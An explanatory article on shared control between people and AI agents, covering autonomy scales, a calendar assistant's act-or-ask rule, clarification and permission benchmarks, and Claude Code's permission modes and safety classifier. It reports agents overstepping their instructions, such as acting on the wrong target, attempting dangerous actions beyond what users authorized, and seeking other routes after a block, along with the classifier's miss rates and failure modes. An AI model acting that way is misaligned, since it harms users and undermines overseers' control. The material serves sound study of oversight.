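# How people and AI agents share control in coding assistants and office software

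## What it means for a person and an agent to share control

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. In programming, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a project's files, change them and run commands on the developer's own computer. In office software, similar agents search mailboxes, draft documents and send messages. The person who gives the task usually stays involved by setting the goal, approving some of the actions, sometimes stopping the agent to correct it, and checking the result. This way of working has spread fast among programmers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents. It also cites a smaller follow-up from April 2026,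 in which the share was 59%.

Delegation means giving an agent a task along with the authority to make certain decisions or take certain actions in carrying it out. The task is usually easy to state, but people often leave the extent of the authority vague. Knowing what an agent does between receiving a request and reporting back helps show where that vagueness arises.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness takes the user's request, adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which requests a single action such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The harness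 carries out any tool call, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which returns control to the user.

Anthropic gives a small worked case in its documentation, a session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. On the first pass the model calls for the test command, and three tests fail. On the next it reads the program file and the file of tests. Then it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The last pass contains only a sentence reporting the fix, so the loop ends. The user supplied a goal and a file name; the model's output determined what to read, what to change and when to test again. (Anthropic counts this session as four turns. OpenAI counts everything from the user's request to the closing message as one turn, so the two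 companies' figures for "turns" do not compare.)

The loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, even if the task isn't finished. According to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The closing message can therefore be a question, and it can also be wrong. The edited files stay on the disk whatever the message reports. Developers who build their own applications on Claude Code's loop can add a fixed cap on passes or spending. A cap of two passes would have ended the auth.ts session before the edit.

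The user can intervene in several ways while the agent is working. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing the Escape key cancels the current tool call and leaves the agent waiting, while a correction typed without stopping the agent reaches the model once the current calls finish. If the user refuses a tool call, the harness passes the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The agent may therefore keep pursuing the same goal after a refusal, which may surprise a user who meant to rule out more than that call.

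### Four questions about control

Mixed autonomy is an arrangement in which a person and an agent each make some of the decisions and take some of the actions in one task. The term has no standard definition in work on software agents. Traffic researchers use it for roads that human-driven and automated cars share, where each car may have a single driver, human or machine. In a coding session, the person and the agent share a single piece of work, and the division between them can change from minute to minute. Four questions define that division at any moment: who decides, who acts, who may start or ask, and who can stop or undo.

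Either the person or the agent can decide what to do while the other does it. A developer can choose a repair and have the agent make it, or accept the agent's choice of repair and type it in by hand. When the user does part of the task by hand after the agent has begun it, that is a takeover. In the 1970s, engineers working on remotely operated undersea vehicles also distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same job at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the job to the other. By that definition, much of a coding session is trading, because the user writes a request, the agent works on it, and control then returns to the user.

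In an ordinary session, only the user can start the work, but the agent can hand the initiative back in two ways. It can stop to ask a clarification question when the model detects uncertainty about what the user wants. It can also show a permission prompt, which the user must approve or refuse before a tool call runs. The two can look alike on the screen, but a permission prompt can appear even when the task is clear, because a rule requires one for that kind of action. The distinction is slightly less clear in Codex, where, as Bolin explains, the harness also gives the model written instructions on when to ask for permission.

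A user can usually stop an agent easily but may not be able to undo what it has already done. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it, which the user can restore. These copies cover only file changes, and Anthropic warns that they cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and live deployments.

### Autonomy, capability and the older scales

An agent's autonomy level is how much it does without the user's involvement, given the product's design and the user's choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for separating autonomy from capability, which people often confuse. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as something developers choose while the model and its tools stay fixed. A very capable agent can therefore be set to consult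 its user before every action, and a limited one can run unattended. The paper's example of a limited agent has only a calculator and processes large volumes of sums in the background. A company can install a stronger model without changing any permissions, or loosen the permissions and keep the old model, so it needs separate reasons for each decision.

Researchers were putting such arrangements on a scale long before language models existed. Engineers still cite a ten-level scale that originated in Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater machines that a person steers from a distance. In the scale's usual form, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few options at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and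 at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and decides for itself whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and leaves the person out.

A permission prompt in a coding agent is recognisably level 5. The scale describes what happens around the prompt less well, because its levels measure first the number of options, then consent, then reporting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each stage in a system can have a different degree of automation, from fully manual to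 fully automatic. For a coding agent, the stages would be reading files and test output, working out the cause of a fault, choosing the repair, and making the edits. A developer might automate every stage except choosing the repair.

There is some experimental evidence that the division of control matters. In a simulated control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that operators had a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation when the system selected among the options, although performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and system generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. These findings may not carry over to software projects, which are very different from the simulated task, but they suggest that more collaboration at every stage does not necessarily improve results.

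### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their own scale on the user's role when interacting with the agent. The five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate these with a research request, but a programming case shows the differences more clearly.

Suppose a developer at a hospital wants an agent's help with a failing test, which checks the dates that the billing program prints on invoices. The fault is in a shared library, a package of code that billing, payroll and several other programs use, and fixing it requires the library's new version. The developer could move every program to the new version, which is tidy, or move only billing and maintain two versions for a while. Nobody has noticed yet that the new version treats midnight differently, so payroll would assign some night shifts to the wrong day if it moved too. Billing's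 tests would still all pass because they do not cover payroll.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest an action but carries out nothing until the user invokes or approves it. Here the developer runs the test, highlights the error and asks what it means. The agent traces the fault to the library and suggests an upgrade command. The developer chooses which programs to upgrade, and either types the command or accepts the suggested one. The developer also has to notice the midnight problem. They have followed every step, but they still need to know, or think to ask, what else uses the library. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, and people learning a skill.

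A *collaborator* (level 2) plans and works alongside the agent. Each can take on parts of the task, and the user can see, edit or take over the agent's work at any point. The agent drafts a plan. The developer strikes out the line about upgrading everything, keeps the decision about which version to use, and asks the agent to find every program that uses the library. Both run commands, and both have a chance to notice the mistake, since the agent's search turns up payroll and the developer knows that payroll depends on dates. However, they can lose track of who is doing what. The developer may assume that the agent has run payroll's tests when its job was only to list the programs.

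At level 3, with the user as a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out most of the work over longer stretches and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may not be able to edit the work directly. In the hospital example, the agent finds the fault and runs every command, but it asks the developer whether to upgrade all the programs or only billing. Whether the developer notices anything depends heavily on how the agent words the question. Listing payroll among the affected programs gives the developer a reason to check, while offering "the newest version" does not. Feng and colleagues say the key requirement at this level is productive and timely consultation, but they leave open how an agent should decide when to consult.

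An *approver* (level 4) is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs consent. The user can specify in advance which actions need consent. Suppose the developer has listed installing new packages. The agent chooses the upgrade for all programs by itself, and the developer only approves or refuses an install command. If they approve, the agent runs it and everything after it. The prompt gives the developer a chance to catch the mistake, but the command contains only a library name and a version number, with nothing about night shifts. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions, and they ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". Because the upgrade looks like a low-stakes decision, it could seem suited to this level and be approved without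 much thought.

At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's activity and whose only control is an emergency off-switch. The agent chooses the upgrade, installs it, confirms that the billing test passes and puts the change into service. If it also runs payroll's tests and they cover midnight, it may detect the error. Otherwise the first person to notice could be a nurse reading a payslip. The off-switch would halt the agent but leave the new library in place. Feng and colleagues ask why anyone should build such agents, given that small errors compound over many steps without a user to intervene. They see a case for them in closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and in tasks where a user's involvement would make the result worse.

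### How well the scale holds up

In the hospital, the agent takes over all the commands at level 3 but the choice of repair only at level 4. A single number cannot show that difference, and other cases fit the scale less well. For example, one developer might make every decision ("upgrade billing only, run these two tests, then stop") and have the agent carry them out. Another might ask a chatbot for a repair and paste its commands into the terminal unread, running everything personally but leaving almost every decision to the chatbot. Neither AI system does anything without its user, so on Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy both belong near the bottom of the scale. Yet their description of an operator, who does the planning, fits only the first developer. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages distinguish the two cases.

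A session can also move between levels. Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine which tool calls run without asking the user, and the user can switch between them with a keystroke. A developer can work out a plan with the agent, let it edit files unattended for ten minutes, then interrupt it and finish by hand, acting roughly as a collaborator, an approver and an operator in turn. Feng and colleagues partly address this by proposing that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate, which would still apply however often the level changed below that maximum. This is sensible to certify about a product, but a manager can learn very little from it about how a particular change was made.

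The proposed method for measuring an agent's level is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. An evaluator would run the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user, and if it succeeded often enough it would count as level 5. If not, the evaluator would add approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until the agent reached the required success rate. The result is the least user involvement with which the agent succeeds. But an agent with a better model would presumably need less help, so it could rise a level with no change to the product's design. The level would then depend on capability, which the definition had excluded.

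An agent's level also doesn't indicate how much protection the user's presence gives. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can earn revenue unaided and one that can do so only after a simple approval. The two are at different levels but pose similar risks. At the hospital, an approver who consents to every install command without reading it protects payroll about as much as an observer does.

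Users may find it hard to tell which of the five roles they have. When Wu and colleagues were preparing a survey of developers, their draft question on autonomy offered the roles as answers, but pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a five-point scale running from close human supervision to independent work by the agent, and put that version to the 203 developers in the final sample. This evidence is modest because the pilot was small, with three people thinking aloud as they answered and another fifteen trying out the survey. Feng and colleagues also wrote their framework mainly for people who design agents, who have more time to study definitions than someone filling in a questionnaire. The new scale is easier to answer because it leaves out the roles, but this also removes most of the information about who decides and who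 acts.

Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's degree of independence says nothing about its understanding of the developer's intention. Neither scale would capture that understanding. The hospital's developer wanted a billing test to pass and never mentioned payroll. An operator would decide whether the request extended to payroll's library while choosing which programs to upgrade. At level 4, the agent has to ask or act on an assumption.

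## When an assistant should act, ask or do nothing: the LookOut calendar assistant

Software designers faced the choice between asking and acting on an assumption long before language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed a rule for making it and illustrated the rule with LookOut, an assistant built at Microsoft Research. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start the next step.)

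LookOut worked inside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, it estimated the probability that the user would want the calendar, then did nothing, asked, or acted. To act, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving. It counted relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If the text was too vague for an exact time, LookOut opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

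LookOut calculated the probability with a text classifier called a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature of a text a weight and finds the boundary that best separates two groups. The developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. During use, if the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a relevant example. It retrained on a schedule that the user chose. Users could also keep LookOut in a manual mode, where it waited for a click. In this mode, they could have it mark its icon with a red tick whenever it would have acted, so they could judge its predictions before relying on them.

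Horvitz does not report the classifier's accuracy or any comparison of people working with and without LookOut. The paper is useful today for its reasoning, which applies to any assistant that is unsure what its user wants.

### The rule for acting

Call the user's goal G, here the wish to make an appointment, and let p be the probability that the user has it, given the message. The assistant can act (A) or not act (N), and the user either has the goal or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Write u(A,G) for the value to the user when the assistant acts and the user has the goal, u(N,no G) for the value when it does not act and the user does not have the goal, and so on. The expected value of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

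Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,no G)

Not acting: p × u(N,G) + (1 − p) × u(N,no G)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that acting is better when

p × [u(A,G) − u(N,G)] > (1 − p) × [u(N,no G) − u(A,no G)]

The bracket on the left is what the user gains from wanted help, and the bracket on the right is what the user loses from unwanted help. Solving for p gives the rule. The assistant should act when

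p > [u(N,no G) − u(A,no G)] / {[u(N,no G) − u(A,no G)] + [u(A,G) − u(N,G)]}

Horvitz calls this threshold p*. It equals the loss from unwanted help divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from wanted help, so it rises as mistakes become more harmful and falls as help becomes more valuable.

### Adding a question

Asking has its own pair of values. Horvitz plots all of them as lines on a graph without numbers, but some invented figures make the result easier to see:

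| | User has the goal | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing still scores 0.4 when the user wants an appointment, because the user can make it by hand. Asking slightly delays a user who wants help and slightly annoys one who doesn't.

If LookOut can only act or do nothing, it should act when p is above 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.625. Once it can also ask, the expected values are p for acting, 1 − 0.6p for doing nothing and 0.7 + 0.15p for asking. To get the highest expected value, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.40, ask when p is between 0.40 and about 0.82, and act when p is higher. At p = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 0.79, compared with 0.64 for doing nothing and 0.60 for acting.

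Suppose an unwanted action deletes files, so its value is −4 instead of 0. The expected value of acting becomes 5p − 4, and the upper threshold rises to about 0.97. The lower threshold stays at 0.40 because it compares asking with doing nothing. LookOut let users set either the values or the two thresholds directly.

LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted anything, but a coding agent usually knows that the user wants something and has to work out exactly what. A developer who types "delete the old branch" certainly wants a branch deleted, but two branches may fit the description. Doing nothing scores 0.4 because it leaves a wanted job undone whichever branch the developer means. Asking scores 0.85 because it gets the job done after a short delay, so it is always better than doing nothing. Acting scores 5p − 4, where p is the probability that the agent has the right branch, so it is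 better than asking only if p is again above about 0.97. With two equally plausible branches, p is 0.5, so the agent should ask.

Partial help often burdens the user less than either a question or a full action. LookOut's week view gave the user a starting point without choosing a time, and Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the goal is uncertain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that offer help unprompted, treats this as a separate choice, "assist", where the agent offers a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. For instance, a coding agent could list the matching branches.

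The expected-value rule can tell the assistant to act even when the user probably does not want help. If wanted help were worth 9 more than doing nothing, and unwanted help only 1 less, the assistant should act whenever the probability that the user wants help is above 0.1. That threshold may be acceptable for opening a calendar but not for sending a message in the user's name. *Proactive Service Agents* holds that a large enough benefit cannot make up for a lack of authorization. One remedy is to exclude unauthorized actions first and use expected value only to choose among the rest.

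### Whether the probability is right

The thresholds are useful only if p is calibrated, meaning that when the assistant estimates 0.8, the user does want the action about 80% of the time. LookOut's estimates could be too high because half of its training messages were relevant to the calendar. Suppose that only a tenth of a user's mail is relevant. A classifier that assumed an even split would give a probability of 0.8 to a message whose wording is four times as common in relevant mail as in other mail, but the correct figure for that inbox is 0.31. LookOut would interrupt the user with a question when it should have done nothing, at least until it had learned from enough of the user's own mail.

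An agent based on a language model usually doesn't calculate p explicitly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tries to supply such a probability for a related choice, whether a weaker model should hand a task to a stronger one. The weaker model estimates its own chance of success and hands over the task when doing so has the higher expected value. The paper's simulations confirm that the method's success depends on how well calibrated these estimates are, and whether current models' uncertainty signals are calibrated well enough is still an open question.

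*CONTRA* (2026) relies less on a model's confidence. For each question a coding agent might ask, it generates programs under alternative answers and keeps the question only if those programs behave differently. This filter is sensible because an answer that changes nothing is not worth an interruption. In its tests, older methods that let the model decide often missed necessary questions, while one that looked for disagreement among sample programs asked many unnecessary ones.

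Someone who checks only an agent's results can miss poor estimates when its guesses turn out well. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, includes a review of 78 runs in which four models successfully completed ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose the item while the request still had at least two plausible meanings that called for different choices. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three.

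### What a question costs

In Horvitz's analysis, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain that the user wants help before it acts. Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar. The delay grew with the message's length and then levelled off, so he had LookOut wait longer for longer messages, up to a limit.

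Small changes in how much a question lowers utility can greatly affect when LookOut should ask. If each question in the example lowered utility by a further 0.1, the range in which LookOut should ask would shrink from 0.40–0.82 to about 0.53–0.71. If the further reduction were 0.17 instead, the range would vanish, leaving only the original choice between acting and not acting.

Each email was a single short decision, but in a long task the value of an answer also depends on when it arrives, because the agent may already have built on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from 84 tasks and supplying it at set points in the agent's work. On short tasks that involved calling various tools, agents told the missing goal 10% of the way through solved 78% of cases in at least one of three attempts.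 This fell to 50% when the goal came at 30%, and to 39% at 70%, about the same as when agents never received it (40%). Missing input data, such as which source to use, lost its value more gradually.

In the study's code-repair tests, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still solved 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the abstract's conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. A late question may therefore be worth asking in programming, where an agent can often revise what it has written. In a separate test on simulated office tasks, the models did not ask especially early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

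The cost also depends on what else the person has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one user. One agent is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is building a checkout and needs to know whether a coupon and a loyalty discount can be combined. Answering either question delays the answer to the other. Wang and colleagues therefore count separate costs for notifying the user, answering and waiting, and prove that no policy that treats each task in isolation is optimal.

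In this model an agent can also search for the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that old records contain it and, if they do, each search has an even chance of finding it. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but this drops to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how tasks delay each other reduced losses by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The simulations optimistically assume that the system knows all these probabilities and that the user's answers are always correct.

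### Whether agents take the stakes into account

In the file-deletion example, the upper threshold rose from 0.82 to 0.97 only because someone had entered the value of −4. LookOut's designers supplied such values, but a coding agent has to infer them from the instruction and its surroundings. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having to infer them affects what agents do.

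The study used 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target (the vaguest used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. Agents ran without permission prompts, and a script compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right object and nothing else.

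The stakes barely affected how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. Vague targets led to many more errors. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share with a fully correct result fell from 67.9% when the target was unique to 8.6% when it was vaguest, and the share that affected a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%.

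The paper's main result is that agents went beyond what the user intended in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and harness. The abstract omits the restriction to runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, which is still high for instructions that no one wrote to cause harm.

How often agents asked questions varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, asked in 1.7%. The harness also affected the rate. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while danger alone does not.

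All five combinations used small or older models, so the exact rates probably do not describe the best agents of late 2026. The test also used only two levels of stakes and conveyed them only through wording. Even so, the results are a serious reason not to assume that an agent will become more careful by itself when it works on a live system.

### Asking for missing information

Newer models have become much better at detecting missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database request, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work, and it can then ask a simulated colleague questions.

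The benchmark scores the agent's questions as well as its finished work. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. Their harmonic mean, called Ask-F1, is low if either is low. An agent that covers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* reported in April 2026 that leading models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the details, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. By early December, the benchmark's leaderboard listed scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 77.33 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 9.67 for GPT-5.4, one of the models in the original study. Better models may not explain all of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored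 24% in the paper and 38.33 on the leaderboard. The scores appear to be success rates, which do not penalize unnecessary questions, and the test's instructions tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available. The results are good evidence that current models can notice missing information, but weaker evidence that they would use a busy person's time well.

The product and its instructions also affect how often an agent asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of task in May with commercial harnesses. At default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. The researchers then tried various instructions and an extra tool for asking, and the best results were 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code. Telling Codex that it must ask raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code improved more when it was told not to infer answers from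 existing code.

An agent that questions a client well at the start may still build faulty software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Agents questioned a simulated client, then built the program without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but only 67% of its programs passed every test.

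### Asking for permission

An agent can know every relevant fact and still lack permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats missing information and missing permission as different reasons to stop. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In one example, the instruction is to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. One version proposes moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, and the other proposes deleting it permanently.

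The scenarios include 48 pairs in which the two versions are meant to differ only in whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action can be reversed or who will see the result. Ten models judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers, but all three agreed on only 79 scenarios.

The models matched the students' majority answer from 50.6% of the time (GPT-OSS-20B) to 73.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). Pochampally wrote a simple rule to show how little such a score can mean. The rule looked for certain risky words and signs of missing information. It scored 69.1%, better than eight of the ten models, yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest score but did not change how often it chose to act in any of the 12 pairs about stakes.

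Most models responded to the stakes when judging a proposed action, unlike the agents in the DevOps study. They chose to act up to 65 percentage points less often when the stakes were higher, and 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs compared also differed in some other way. Whether the user had requested the action had the largest effect, changing how often every model chose to act by at least 78 points. The students were more lenient, and most of them would have let the agent proceed in 8 of the 12 cases where the action went beyond the request.

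All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out tasks than when they judged proposed actions. The tasks came from 48 of the scenarios, and the models used simulated tools to do them. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 32.5% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the models carrying out tasks saw no proposed action and no mention of permission. But anyone who assesses an agent by asking it to judge described actions may well overestimate how often it will check with its user.

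Written rules made the models much more reliable. Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies on when to act and when to ask, and their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and artificial, and someone had to foresee each kind of action to write the policy. Where that is possible, stating which actions need consent is likely to work better than relying on the agent to judge.

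## Who approves an agent's commands: permission prompts and auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code lets users write rules about which actions need their consent. At first, it showed the user a permission prompt for commands that no rule covered. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the permission classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on March 24 as a preview for the Team plan, and by July 10 every Claude Code user could choose it. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. The newest versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on any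 plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### From a request to a decision

Before running an agent's tool call, such as a shell command, the harness compares it with the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule shows a permission prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run. The harness checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. If a user denies every command beginning with "aws", the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, the agent cannot run "aws s3 ls" to list stored files, even if another rule allows exactly that command.

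The harness enforces these rules whatever text the model produces, whereas an instruction such as "never push to the main branch" only influences what the agent attempts. But rules for shell commands match a command's wording, and the same program can run under different wording, so Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. When a restriction has to hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach.

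If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and asks whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it along with all later commands that begin the same way (for example, with "npm test"), approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment ends the agent's turn.

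When a user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same project. Lasting approvals can cover more than the user intended. For example, GitHub warns that if users of its Copilot coding assistant approve a delete command for the rest of the session when asked about one file, they also allow every other use of that command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve when they are tired or short of time.

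### The six permission modes

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project and a few other harmless actions | The user sees a prompt | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands in the project | The user sees a prompt | Code the user is reviewing as it changes |
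| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands the classifier approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan | Exploring a codebase before changing it |
| Auto | Anything the classifier does not block | The agent tries another way | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reading, and tools the user approved in advance | The harness refuses them | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still prompt | Isolated machines only |

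Three of these modes suit a developer who wants no interruptions. "Don't ask" blocks an unfamiliar command, "bypass permissions" runs it, and auto mode leaves the decision to the classifier. Deny rules apply in all six modes. Ask rules still apply in auto and bypass modes, so a user can keep a prompt for a few chosen commands and let the rest run.

Plan mode moves the user's decision earlier. The agent researches the task and writes a proposal, which the user can edit, reject or approve. A user who approves it also chooses whether the agent continues in auto mode or asks about each edit.

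### How the classifier decides

The classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions. When a session enters auto mode, the harness sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command. It applies the user's remaining rules first, then lets through most read-only actions and most edits inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier before they run.

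The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple look-ups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons. An agent's explanation could lead the classifier to treat a dangerous action as safe, and a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. But without the results, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the omitted material, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. When Anthropic removed the user's messages instead, the classifier blocked things that users had plainly requested.

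The classifier is instructed to consider what an action would really do and whether the user authorized it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. By default it also blocks deploying software to production, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data externally. It allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists.

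The classifier also blocks actions that match a boundary the user has stated in conversation, such as "don't push". However, the harness condenses long conversations, and the boundary can be lost if this removes the message that stated it. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is condensed.

Each review has up to two stages. First the model gives a single yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning only if the first answer is to block. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

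Adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude attempted dangerous actions beyond what an employee had authorized. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For instance, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

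These results date from the launch, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives only the words "Blocked by classifier" and looks for another way to proceed. The user sees a notification and can approve the action for a retry from a list of recent denials. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and the classifier blocked its attempt to assign a role with full control of the whole account.

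After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the session total. At the 0.4% rate of false blocks, an agent doing only harmless things would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. However, false blocks probably come in clusters, because if the classifier has no information that a company's server is trusted, it may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this kind of context. If nobody can answer a prompt, as in an automated run, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues.

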